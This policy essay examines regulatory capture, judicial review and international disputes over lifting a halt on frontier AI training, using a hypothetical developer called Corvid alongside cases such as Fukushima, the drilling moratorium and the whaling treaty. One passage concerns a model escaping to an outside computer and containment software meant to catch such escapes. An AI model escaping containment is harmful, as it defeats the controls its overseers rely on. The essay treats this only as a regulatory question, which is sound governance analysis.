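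A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had told the companies that they didn't need to plan for a long loss of all power, and then asked them to write the justification. The inquiry obtained proof of this only by using its legal powers, after officials had failed to respond to several requests.

The inquiry also found evidence of intent. TEPCO feared that new rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, so it opposed them aggressively and drew out negotiations through the industry's federation. These findings come close to meeting all of Carpenter and Moss's conditions. However, the regulators had their own reasons to avoid stricter rules, since they had assured the public for years that the plants were safe. Some of their failures might have happened without pressure from TEPCO.

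Three other commissions, including TEPCO's own, investigated the accident. Their sponsors distrusted one another, but the commissions mostly agreed that oversight had been weak.

### Large losses for a few, small benefits for many

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely when technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions, and a halt adds to the pressure because the companies' losses grow every day.

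In September 2026 Olson reported that Anthropic would probably soon file to sell shares to the public, seeking $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. If investors expect a return of 10% a year, delaying all of Anthropic's profits by one day would cost them about $550 million. A halt on training would cost less, because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, but even a tenth of that is $55 million a day. Once the shares were trading, pension funds and ordinary savers would share these losses, and Anthropic would have many more allies in asking for a restart.

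The benefits of caution are spread across many more people. Suppose that another month of halt would cost Corvid $2 billion but reduce the risk of a disaster by an amount worth $30 to each of 340 million Americans, or about $10 billion in total. The country should wait another month, but no one would hire a lobbyist to secure a $30 benefit. Stigler's theory depends on this imbalance. As ProMarket (2021) explains, a compact group of producers can organise more successfully than the public.

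### How AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 experts how the industry influenced American AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means shaping the questions that politicians consider. Thirteen named advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. Seven named the industry's social status, and seven its influence on the media. The experts worried mostly about absent or weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. The counts reflect informed opinion rather than measured influence, and they predate the industry's big spending on the 2026 elections.

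Agenda-setting is hard to detect because it leaves few records. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 for assumptions about AI that the participants shared. A similar study of a hearing on a restart could reveal whether everyone assumed that development must resume soon. If they did, they may have discussed only how to resume it.

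AI super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A halt would cost Anthropic's investors an estimated $55 million a day, so spending another $79 million to end it two days sooner would still save them money. The money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit,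 on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

The two networks spent the most on the June Democratic congressional primary of Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. In November, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina lost despite $4.8 million of support from groups linked to Leading the Future.

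These results show that the spending didn't reliably decide who won, but it could still influence a vote on a halt. A legislator who wins easily may still fear an $8 million campaign next time. Carpenter and Moss describe theories in which threats of political retaliation scare officials away from serving the public. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Spending on safe seats can hardly change who wins, but it may earn the gratitude of people who will be in Congress when it considers a restart.

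Direct lobbying costs much less. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Small sums can be effective because regulators need information and companies supply it. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee studied nearly 1,700 public comments on proposed federal rules and found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. This isn't necessarily capture, since the businesses may have had better arguments.

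Jobs and money also connect the industry to the people who check its work. Olson notes that many AI safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the companies' models. Critics cite such ties between METR and Anthropic as a reason not to trust METR as an independent evaluator. Carpenter and Moss discuss a member of the US communications regulator who cast a pivotal vote in decisions that favored the industry, then took a senior job at a company the agency regulated. They consider capture plausible in such cases but say this kind of evidence doesn't prove it, just as a son's quarrel with his father shortly before the father's murder makes the son a suspect without proving his guilt.

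Companies can influence both officials and research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a paper calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was Meta's vice president for AI research. Their advice may have been good, but policymakers should know about such ties, including those of scientists who advise on a restart.

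Developers can also oppose almost any halt by pointing to China. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several benchmarks. Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) that David Sacks, a White House adviser who also invests in AI, warned that the United States could lose its lead and argued for light regulation. Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, in a passage that Mowshowitz summarises and endorses. The argument about China is sometimes right, so the body deciding whether to lift a halt can't ignore it. But that body should get its estimate of China's progress from an intelligence agency or another source that doesn't profit from a restart.

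### When a leading company wants its rivals halted

A company can also gain from a halt that stops its competitors. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to keep new companies out, and pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. Rules that improve safety can have a similar effect. Conversable Economist (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe much more easily than small ones.

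Sacks has made this charge against Anthropic repeatedly. In October 2025 he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). In March 2026 he complained that Anthropic wanted to make companies get Washington's permission before releasing models or selling AI chips, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group. Olson reports that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have also argued that a slowdown negotiated by the leading companies could freeze their lead. Such a slowdown might bring restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and many American companies use because they are cheap. Those restrictions would remove some of the leading companies' strongest competition on price.

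In an August post that The Code reproduces, Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic also wants stricter government tests for frontier models than for others, and a slowdown that restrains only the very best models. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei considers it too simple to say that regulation always helps big companies or always restrains them, because the effect depends on what the rules contain.

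Amodei is right that the details matter. Suppose Corvid is three months ahead of a smaller rival, Heron. If a halt stops all training, Heron stays three months behind for as long as it lasts, as Sacks fears. If it stops only work beyond Corvid's present level, Heron can catch up, as Amodei intends, but can't overtake. If Corvid then gets permission to restart first because it can afford more people to write its safety case, its lead will grow. A regulator could reduce this advantage by paying for some of the smaller company's tests.

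Sacks's charge doesn't yet meet Carpenter and Moss's test. Anthropic has campaigned for regulation and might profit from it, but the test also requires evidence that the company knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest. In March Sacks himself conceded that Anthropic's motives might be ideological. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that the company's leaders weren't faking their concern. Still, sincere people can propose rules that happen to benefit them, so legislators should work out who would gain from each version of a halt.

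Whoever decides whether to lift a halt should also examine the interests of those who oppose it. Investors in AI companies may gain from a premature restart, as a leading developer may from a long halt. An industry can capture a regulator to weaken its rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think most of the recent debate about capture has been about this kind.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

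A cooling-off period would bar officials who rule on restarts from working for a developer for, say, two years after they leave government. But few people understand frontier models, and many of them would refuse a government job that later kept them out of their profession. The government could pay former officials while they waited. Paying 50 of them $195,200 each would cost about $10 million a year, roughly what Congress gives CAISI. The law would also need separate rules for officials who own shares in a developer or recently worked for one.

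A regulator that has to publish its reasons can't easily hold Heron to a stricter standard than Corvid. However, officials can write respectable reasons for a decision they made under pressure, and Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission asked the companies to write its reasons. The regulator should therefore also publish its technical staff's original assessment, with only genuine secrets removed, and a record of its meetings with the company.

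Fixed terms protect officials from dismissal where the constitution allows it, but an official who hopes for reappointment still has to please whoever decides on it. A single long term without reappointment solves that problem, though the official may still be thinking about the next job. It would also make an official captured by industry as hard to remove as an honest one.

A levy on developers could free the regulator from annual budget fights. Five companies paying $20 million each would raise $100 million a year, about what the sponsor of the CAISI bill thinks the center needs. But the regulator could come to depend on the companies it oversees. Carpenter and Moss describe banks choosing the markets or legal form that put them under the least rigorous regulator, and AI developers could similarly threaten to move abroad. The law should fix the levy in advance and keep collecting it during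 a halt, so that the regulator doesn't lose income by refusing a restart.

In an adversarial review, the government would pay a separate team to argue against each restart and give it access to the same evidence the regulator has. The team would represent the many people who each have too little at stake to hire a lobbyist. The law would need to limit the time for argument to avoid hearings as long as those over Three Mile Island. The team could become a formality if the regulator were free to ignore it, so the law could require the regulator to answer the team's main objections in writing before a restart takes effect.

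## Preparing the decision for review by the courts

If Corvid's regulator has to answer objections in writing, whoever loses can take those answers to a judge. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The judge can ask whether the regulator had the power to lift the halt and whether its reasons fit the evidence, but is not supposed to decide whether the training run is safe. A court can therefore overturn a sensible decision because the regulator explained it badly.

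Most American challenges rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Act covers only government agencies, so nobody could have used it against OpenAI's decision to resume training in October 2026. Congress can also exempt agencies from it. The export control law behind the Commerce Department's June order exempts most decisions made under that law, so a challenger would have had to argue mainly that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

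### Who can sue

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means a concrete injury, present or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. A developer can easily show this. If the regulator refuses to let Corvid restart, Corvid loses money every day, and a favorable ruling might end the loss. Some statutes also specify which court to use. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under one procurement law has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. Businesses that depend on the halted work may have standing too. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), an Eastern District of Louisiana case about a halt to oil drilling, the plaintiffs owned supply ships and shipyards and had already lost contracts.

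Someone who fears the restart has a harder time showing an injury, because the harm hasn't happened and a judge may call it speculative. A small risk can be enough if it falls on many people separately. In 2006 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged a rule that let companies keep using a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The lowest estimate of each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from the rule was about 1 in 200,000. But the group had nearly half a million members, so the rule would probably give two to four of them the disease, and the appeals court in Washington accepted this as an injury.

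The same arithmetic doesn't work for an AI disaster that would kill everyone or no one. If Corvid's restart carried a 1 in 200,000 chance of such a disaster, the chance that it would kill at least one member of the group would also be 1 in 200,000, however large the group. A much higher estimate, such as 1% a month, might persuade a court, but the group would probably have to get the evidence for it from Corvid.

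A competitor may find it easier to sue over the restart than someone who fears for their life. Courts often accept lost business as an injury, so Heron, Corvid's smaller rival, could argue that it would lose customers because of the restart. Heron would also have to show that Congress meant the law to protect interests like its own.

Congress can't remove the requirement that people who sue show an injury, but it can give those who have one a way into court. Nuclear law lets people whose interests a licensing decision may affect ask to take part in the hearing, and then appeal. Residents near Three Mile Island used this route to challenge the restart of Unit 1. Their group, People Against Nuclear Energy, argued that the restart would cause severe anxiety and damage community life, and that the National Environmental Policy Act required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to study these effects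 first. The appeals court in Washington agreed in 1982, but the residents ultimately gained little.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Metropolitan Edison v. PANE* (1983). Justice William Rehnquist accepted that fear could harm the residents' health. But the Act concerns the physical environment, and he held that a harm counts only if it has a reasonably close causal connection to a physical change. The residents' anxiety would come from their awareness that the restart created a risk of an accident. A risk is not itself a physical change, so the connection was too remote. Rehnquist added that people who think a policy isn't worth its risks should take that disagreement to politicians.

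The case depended on the wording of one statute, so Congress could require an AI regulator to consider public fear. Unless it does, opponents of a restart would do better to challenge the regulator's estimate of the danger.

### When is a decision final?

The Administrative Procedure Act generally allows challenges only to final decisions. A decision is final when the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow. If Corvid's nine scientists advise the regulator to refuse a restart, Corvid has to wait until the regulator acts on their advice before it can sue.

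An informal announcement can still count as a final decision. On 27 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth posted on X that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, effective immediately. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California treated part of this post as a final decision in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The government argued that Hegseth couldn't have meant it as an order because he had no power to issue one. Lin answered that accepting this argument would defeat the purpose of reviewing whether officials exceed their powers. By the same reasoning, Corvid could probably challenge a post that ordered it to stop training. A request, like the one OpenAI received about GPT-5.6, is much harder to challenge because the company can legally refuse.

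A regulator could also avoid making a final decision by never answering Corvid. The Act lets a court order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably, but judges tend to tolerate delay unless a statute sets a deadline. Even when a court does intervene, it can usually order the regulator only to make a decision, and the regulator can still decide against Corvid.

### Why a judge blocked the drilling moratorium

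Once a court has accepted a case, it must set the decision aside if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. The Supreme Court explained the test in *State Farm* (1983). An agency fails if it relied on factors that Congress didn't intend, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be explained by its expertise. The agency in that case had withdrawn a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, and the Court applied the same test to withdrawing a safety rule as to imposing one. A regulator therefore needs reasons to lift a halt just as much as to keep one. Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), an agency must also acknowledge a change of position, and explain itself more fully if its new findings contradict its old ones. If Corvid's regulator found the run dangerous in March and safe in June,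 it would have to explain what had changed.

The 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling failed this test within a month. On 20 April an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers and started a huge oil spill. After a 30-day review, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar stopped new deepwater drilling for six months, including work on 33 wells that already had permits. On 22 June, Judge Martin Feldman of the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium until a full trial.

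Salazar's report stated that seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had reviewed its recommendations. Five of them, along with three other experts, publicly objected that they had never agreed to a blanket moratorium. The draft they saw would have halted only exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet. The final moratorium began at 500 feet, a figure that was not in the report. The government later explained that drilling below 500 feet requires floating rigs, but Feldman couldn't see how the government's equipment tests supported that limit.

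Feldman also found no sign that Salazar had considered suspending individual rigs until they met the new safety rules. Most of the rigs with permits had passed an inspection since the explosion. The report did not estimate how long the safety improvements would take, so nothing in it showed why the halt should last six months.

Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" David Guest, a lawyer for environmental groups that had joined the government's side, argued in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that after a jumbo jet crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew the cause. This is a good argument for a broad halt, since a fault that nobody understands may exist elsewhere. But a judge can generally uphold a decision only for reasons the agency gave at the time, and Salazar's report didn't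 properly make this argument.

In the Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar's Statement Regarding the Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010), Salazar insisted that the moratorium was "the right decision" and announced an appeal. The appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium. On 12 July, 20 days after losing in the district court, Salazar ordered a second one, which became the subject of the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar*. The second moratorium came with a longer explanation and was based on the type of drilling equipment instead of the depth. Salazar lifted it in October, ahead of schedule.

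Feldman held the department in contempt for imposing the second halt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2012. The injunction from the Eastern District of Louisiana (2010) had blocked only the May moratorium and the notice that put it into effect. The department was still slow to issue permits after October. In February 2011 Feldman gave officials 30 days to decide on five applications, but an appeals court soon suspended that order. Although the companies won their case quickly, the government kept most of its halt by issuing a second one with a better explanation.

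### How far would a court defer to the regulator?

Suppose the regulator lets Corvid restart. In its order, the regulator predicts how the model will behave, interprets a phrase in the law, and leaves out a possible danger. A judge would treat each of these differently.

Corvid's regulator predicts that the model has less than a 1% chance of reaching an outside computer in the next month. A court would probably accept this prediction if the regulator explained how it arrived at the figure. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that required nuclear licensing boards to assume that permanently stored waste would have no significant effect on the environment. The Court held that a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had openly discussed the uncertainty,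 which helped its case. Corvid's regulator would have a much weaker claim to deference if it concealed that two of its nine scientists put the risk at 20%.

The law allows a restart once a developer has "effective containment". The regulator interprets this to include software that detects an escape and ends it within a minute. Judges generally used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear phrase, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, so a judge could rule that a model that escaped for a minute was not contained. Congress can still expressly leave the definition of "effective containment" to the regulator. A court would then check that the regulator had stayed within the limits Congress set and had given sound reasons.

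The order considers the dangers of this run, but not those of the stronger models that Corvid will build with its help. In *Seven County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about how far an environmental study should go. It reversed an appeals court, which had rejected the approval of an 88-mile railway in Utah partly because officials hadn't fully studied the oil drilling and refining the railway might encourage. Corvid's regulator would certainly cite the case, but it might not be enough to defend the order. The case concerned a law that requires agencies to study environmental effects, not to prevent them. If the AI law required the regulator to consider later models, ignoring them would fail the *State Farm* test.

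Opponents of the restart would therefore be most likely to win by disputing the meaning of "effective containment" and least likely to win by disputing the prediction, although the prediction matters most for safety. Courts can't make up for a regulator that lacks the expertise to predict well.

### What a court can order

A court that finds a decision unlawful usually sets it aside and sends the matter back to the agency. What happens next depends on what the agency decided and on the default in the law. In the table, the default is that the halt continues until someone lifts it.

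| What the court finds unlawful | What usually follows |
|---|---|
| An order imposing a halt | Development can resume unless the regulator issues a better order |
| A refusal to lift a halt | The halt continues while the regulator decides again |
| An order lifting a halt | The halt returns, but the developer may already have trained a stronger model |
| A failure to decide | The court can set a deadline but not choose the answer |

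A judge can also leave a flawed decision in force while the agency corrects it. The choice depends on how serious the errors are and how much disruption setting the decision aside would cause. Lin cited a case in which doing so might have caused regional blackouts. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court added that a weak environmental study doesn't necessarily justify canceling an approval, unless a better study might have led the agency to refuse it.

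Because a case can take years, both sides often fight hardest over a temporary order that suspends the decision until the court rules. The judge considers who is likely to win, whether the challenger faces harm that money can't repair, how the order would affect the other side, and the public interest. Feldman ruled 15 days after Hornbeck sued, which is fast for a court but long enough for a training run to make considerable progress. A law could postpone every restart until three weeks after the regulator publishes its decision, so that a judge has time to hear a request to suspend that decision.

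### National security and retaliation

Officials may describe a halt as a matter of national security in the hope that judges will not interfere with it. In 2026, two courts disagreed about how much that description should protect the government in its dispute with Anthropic.

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two statutes, excluding it from certain defense work. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington.

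Judge Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found that its whole rationale was in a four-page memo written after Hegseth had announced the decision. It rested on the risk that Anthropic might disable Claude during military operations. After Anthropic provided evidence that it couldn't reach models once the military had them, the government argued instead that a future version might be sabotaged. The memo's author was also negotiating a contract with Anthropic, and wrote to the company the day after the designation that "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext.

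Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Once Anthropic had shown that its public criticism was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that criticism, and it did not. Lin held that officials should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, since there was no emergency. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Writing for a group that supported the government, Thayer objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

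On 25 September, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority, led by Judge Gregory Katsas, called for "more deference" on national security assessments and held that the statute covers what a company does, whatever its motive. It traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and not to its speech, as the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with deliberate, deceptive subversion. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, criticises the ruling.

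The rulings differ partly because the statute Lin applied concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the other covers acts by any person. The Washington ruling may not last, either. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

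A developer challenging a halt on national security grounds may not get quick relief. In April the Washington judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. MeriTalk quotes them comparing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military procurement during a war. A court might likewise consider Corvid's losses small compared with a national danger.

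But neither ruling allows a regulator to punish Corvid for criticising it. If Corvid's chief executive attacks the regulator in a newspaper and the regulator then refuses a restart, it may have to prove that it would have refused anyway. Safety tests that Corvid failed before the article appeared would be good evidence.

### Japanese courts and approved reactors

In Japan, a judge can stop a reactor without finding that the regulator acted unlawfully. Residents can sue the power company directly and argue that the reactor threatens their lives and health, so the judge has to consider the danger itself.

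In March 2016 the Otsu District Court ordered Kansai Electric to stop its Takahama 3 and 4 reactors, which the Nuclear Regulation Authority had cleared. The 29 residents who brought the case lived in a neighboring prefecture. The court found that the company hadn't adequately explained its precautions against earthquakes, among other things. Kansai shut down Takahama 3 the next day, the first time a Japanese court order had stopped a running reactor. The Osaka High Court found the Authority's standards reasonable and reversed the order in March 2017, after the reactors had lost a year of operation.

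The Hiroshima High Court stopped the Ikata 3 reactor in December 2017 because it thought the owner, Shikoku Electric, had underestimated the danger from Mount Aso, a volcano about 130 kilometres away. The order would have expired at the end of September 2018, but another panel of the same court lifted it a few days earlier, after judging that a catastrophic eruption was very unlikely during the reactor's lifetime.

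These lawsuits let people who fear a restart raise their safety concerns in court, which they often can't do under American standing rules. But the judges had less expertise than the Authority and disagreed with one another about the same reactors. A legislature that allowed similar claims over frontier AI could send them all to one court with technical advisers and set short deadlines for appeals.

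### Review in the European Union

The EU's General Court hears challenges to the European Commission's decisions, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A company that receives a decision has two months to sue. Other people generally must show that the decision concerns them directly and individually. Under a 1963 ruling, this means that something must distinguish them from everyone else. A citizen who fears a danger to the whole population would almost certainly fail this test, so developers have an even greater advantage than in the United States.

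On complex technical questions, EU judges look for a manifest error, but they also check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion. They also allow for caution, as in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), where they upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although an EU scientific committee had found no immediate risk. EU institutions could depart from the committee's conclusion because they gave scientific reasons of comparable weight. The Commission could probably defend keeping a restriction on an AI model in the same way. A lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend the Commission's decision, but the court can suspend it in urgent cases.

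### What the decider should record

Whoever decides on Corvid's restart should put the following in writing before announcing the decision:

1. The legal power it is using, and how it interprets any unclear words such as "effective containment".
2. The evidence it relied on, with dates, including results that point the other way.
3. What each outside expert reviewed and concluded. If the decision changes after their review, the experts should see the new version before the regulator claims their support.
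4. The reason for every limit. If the order covers runs above a certain amount of compute, the evidence should support that amount and not one twice as large.
5. The alternatives it considered, such as allowing only smaller runs, and why it rejected them.
6. What has changed since the halt began, especially if the regulator now rejects one of its earlier findings.
7. How uncertain its predictions are, and why it is acting despite the uncertainty.
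8. What it told Corvid and the restart's opponents, how they replied, and why it rejected their main objections. If it acted before hearing from them, it should explain the emergency.
9. Who wrote the technical assessment and when, and any contact those people had with politicians or with officials negotiating with Corvid.
10. What would happen if a court set the decision aside, including whether Corvid could stop the run safely and what should happen to any model it had trained in the meantime.

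## When countries that share a halt disagree about ending it

Countries that share a halt have no judge to settle a dispute about ending it unless they have agreed to accept one, and any of them can later withdraw its consent. A judge can end a dispute between Corvid and its regulator because both have to obey their country's courts.

One country in a shared halt may want to resume while the others don't. All of them may want to resume, but on different terms, for example because one government trusts the developer's tests and another wants to run its own. Or one country may suspect that another has already resumed. One kind of disagreement can lead to another, since a government that keeps losing votes has a motive to restart in secret.

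### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits under a 1946 treaty, voted to reduce all commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Changing a limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast, and the halt passed with one vote to spare, 25 to 7 with five abstentions. Lifting it takes the same majority, so just over a quarter of the members voting can keep it in place.

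The members had promised to reconsider by 1990. Their scientists designed a cautious method for calculating sustainable catches. The chair of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 when the Commission failed to adopt it. The Commission accepted the method a year later but has never used it to set a commercial limit. Many members had come to oppose commercial whaling on principle, so evidence that a small catch was sustainable couldn't change their votes.

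The whaling treaty exempts any member that objects to a new limit within 90 days. Norway objected to the whaling moratorium in 1982 and has hunted whales commercially since 1993. Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. It then killed whales under a clause that permits hunting for research, and sold the meat.

Australia sued Japan because it believed Japan's Antarctic research program was really commercial whaling. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled, by 12 votes to 4, that the program was not for purposes of scientific research. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic for one season, then started a new program. In 2015 it also stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine life.

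In September 2018 Japan proposed allowing commercial catches from healthy whale stocks and making it easier to set limits by a simple majority. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27. Japan gave notice in December, left the treaty on 30 June 2019, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It also gave up hunting in the Antarctic, and its total catch fell.

The moratorium survived these defections partly because most countries didn't want to hunt whales, and partly because Norway and Japan do limited harm with each whale they catch. With frontier AI, a single restart could do most of the harm the halt was meant to prevent. An AI treaty therefore shouldn't copy the right to object, although some governments may refuse to join without it. The treaty also needs to limit exemptions for safety research, or a country could do forbidden training and label it safety research.

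### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

The EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops in late 1998 without ever voting for a pause. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and on tracing modified ingredients. Together they had enough votes to block the qualified majority that an approval required. The European Commission could have decided when governments were deadlocked, but for years it did not.

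The new rules took full effect in April 2004. That month ministers still could not agree on the first application, for a modified sweet maize, so the decision passed to the Commission. On 19 May the Commission ended the pause by approving the maize for import as food, but not for planting.

In 2010 the Commission approved a genetically modified potato for planting, again without a qualified majority, and Hungary challenged the decision. The EU's General Court annulled it in 2013 because the Commission had not followed the required procedure. In 2015 the EU changed the law to let each country ban planting such crops in its own territory. Seventeen countries and parts of two others did so within months.

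Letting a neutral body break a deadlock can work if governments accept that body's authority. EU members were already bound by a common legal system, but the United States and China are not. Local opt-outs would also achieve much less for AI than for crops. Hungary can keep genetically modified potatoes out of its fields, but banning training at home wouldn't protect it from a model that escapes from an American data center.

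The pause also led to a dispute with countries outside it. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006, after the pause had ended, a WTO panel found that the EU had caused undue delay. If members of an AI halt restrict trade with outsiders, they should expect similar complaints.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

After two crashes killed 346 people, China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed two days later, after most other major regulators. The regulators all wanted the aircraft to fly again eventually, but they disagreed about what Boeing had to do first and whose judgement to trust.

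Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, other regulators had largely relied on the FAA's approval of American aircraft. The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, and a House committee found that some of them had known of safety concerns and not passed them on. After the crashes, other regulators no longer accepted the FAA's approval alone. The FAA cleared the aircraft on 18 November 2020. Europe's regulator cleared it on 27 January 2021 after its own review. Its requirements differed in places. For example, it let pilots cut power to a stall warning that was sounding by mistake. China approved the changes in December 2021, but passenger flights there did not resume until January 2023.

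Europe and China both have companies that compete with Boeing, so a critic could suspect them of delaying for commercial reasons, though this is less convincing for Europe, whose review took only ten weeks longer than America's. The FAA had also invited nine foreign regulators, including China's, to examine how it had certified the aircraft, which let them study the same evidence and still decide separately.

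For AI, sharing evidence would be useful, but separate decisions would be much less so. China kept the 737 MAX out of its airspace by refusing to clear it, but refusing to lift an AI halt would not protect anyone in China from a training run in Texas. The loss of trust seen with the 737 MAX could also easily happen again. ThePrint quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who says that China has expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. If the United States approved a restart after a review that relied on the developer's own staff, China would have good reason to doubt that decision.

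### How countries leave a treaty

A country that cannot persuade the others may leave the agreement. None of the eight treaties or treaty pairs that Finke surveyed has criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly specify how one member can withdraw.

| Treaty | Notice required | Reason required | Who has withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | None | Japan |
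| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | Extraordinary events | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | Extraordinary events | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1985, 1987) | 1 year | None | Nobody |
| START, on nuclear arms (1991) | 6 months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
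| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year | None | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |

Finke gives the notice period for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X requires three. A withdrawing country must also explain which "extraordinary events" it considers a threat to its supreme interests. Because the country makes that judgment itself, the requirement hardly stops it from leaving.

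North Korea found a loophole in the notice period for leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal. An AI treaty could avoid this loophole by stating that a suspended notice period has to start again.

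Finke recommends letting countries leave a halt on frontier AI after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. This is meant to let members withdraw in time to stay ahead if a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begins building a data center for them. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data center is 12 months, but a developer has completed one frontier facility in about four months. A notice period longer than four months could leave members bound by the treaty while the outside country began training.

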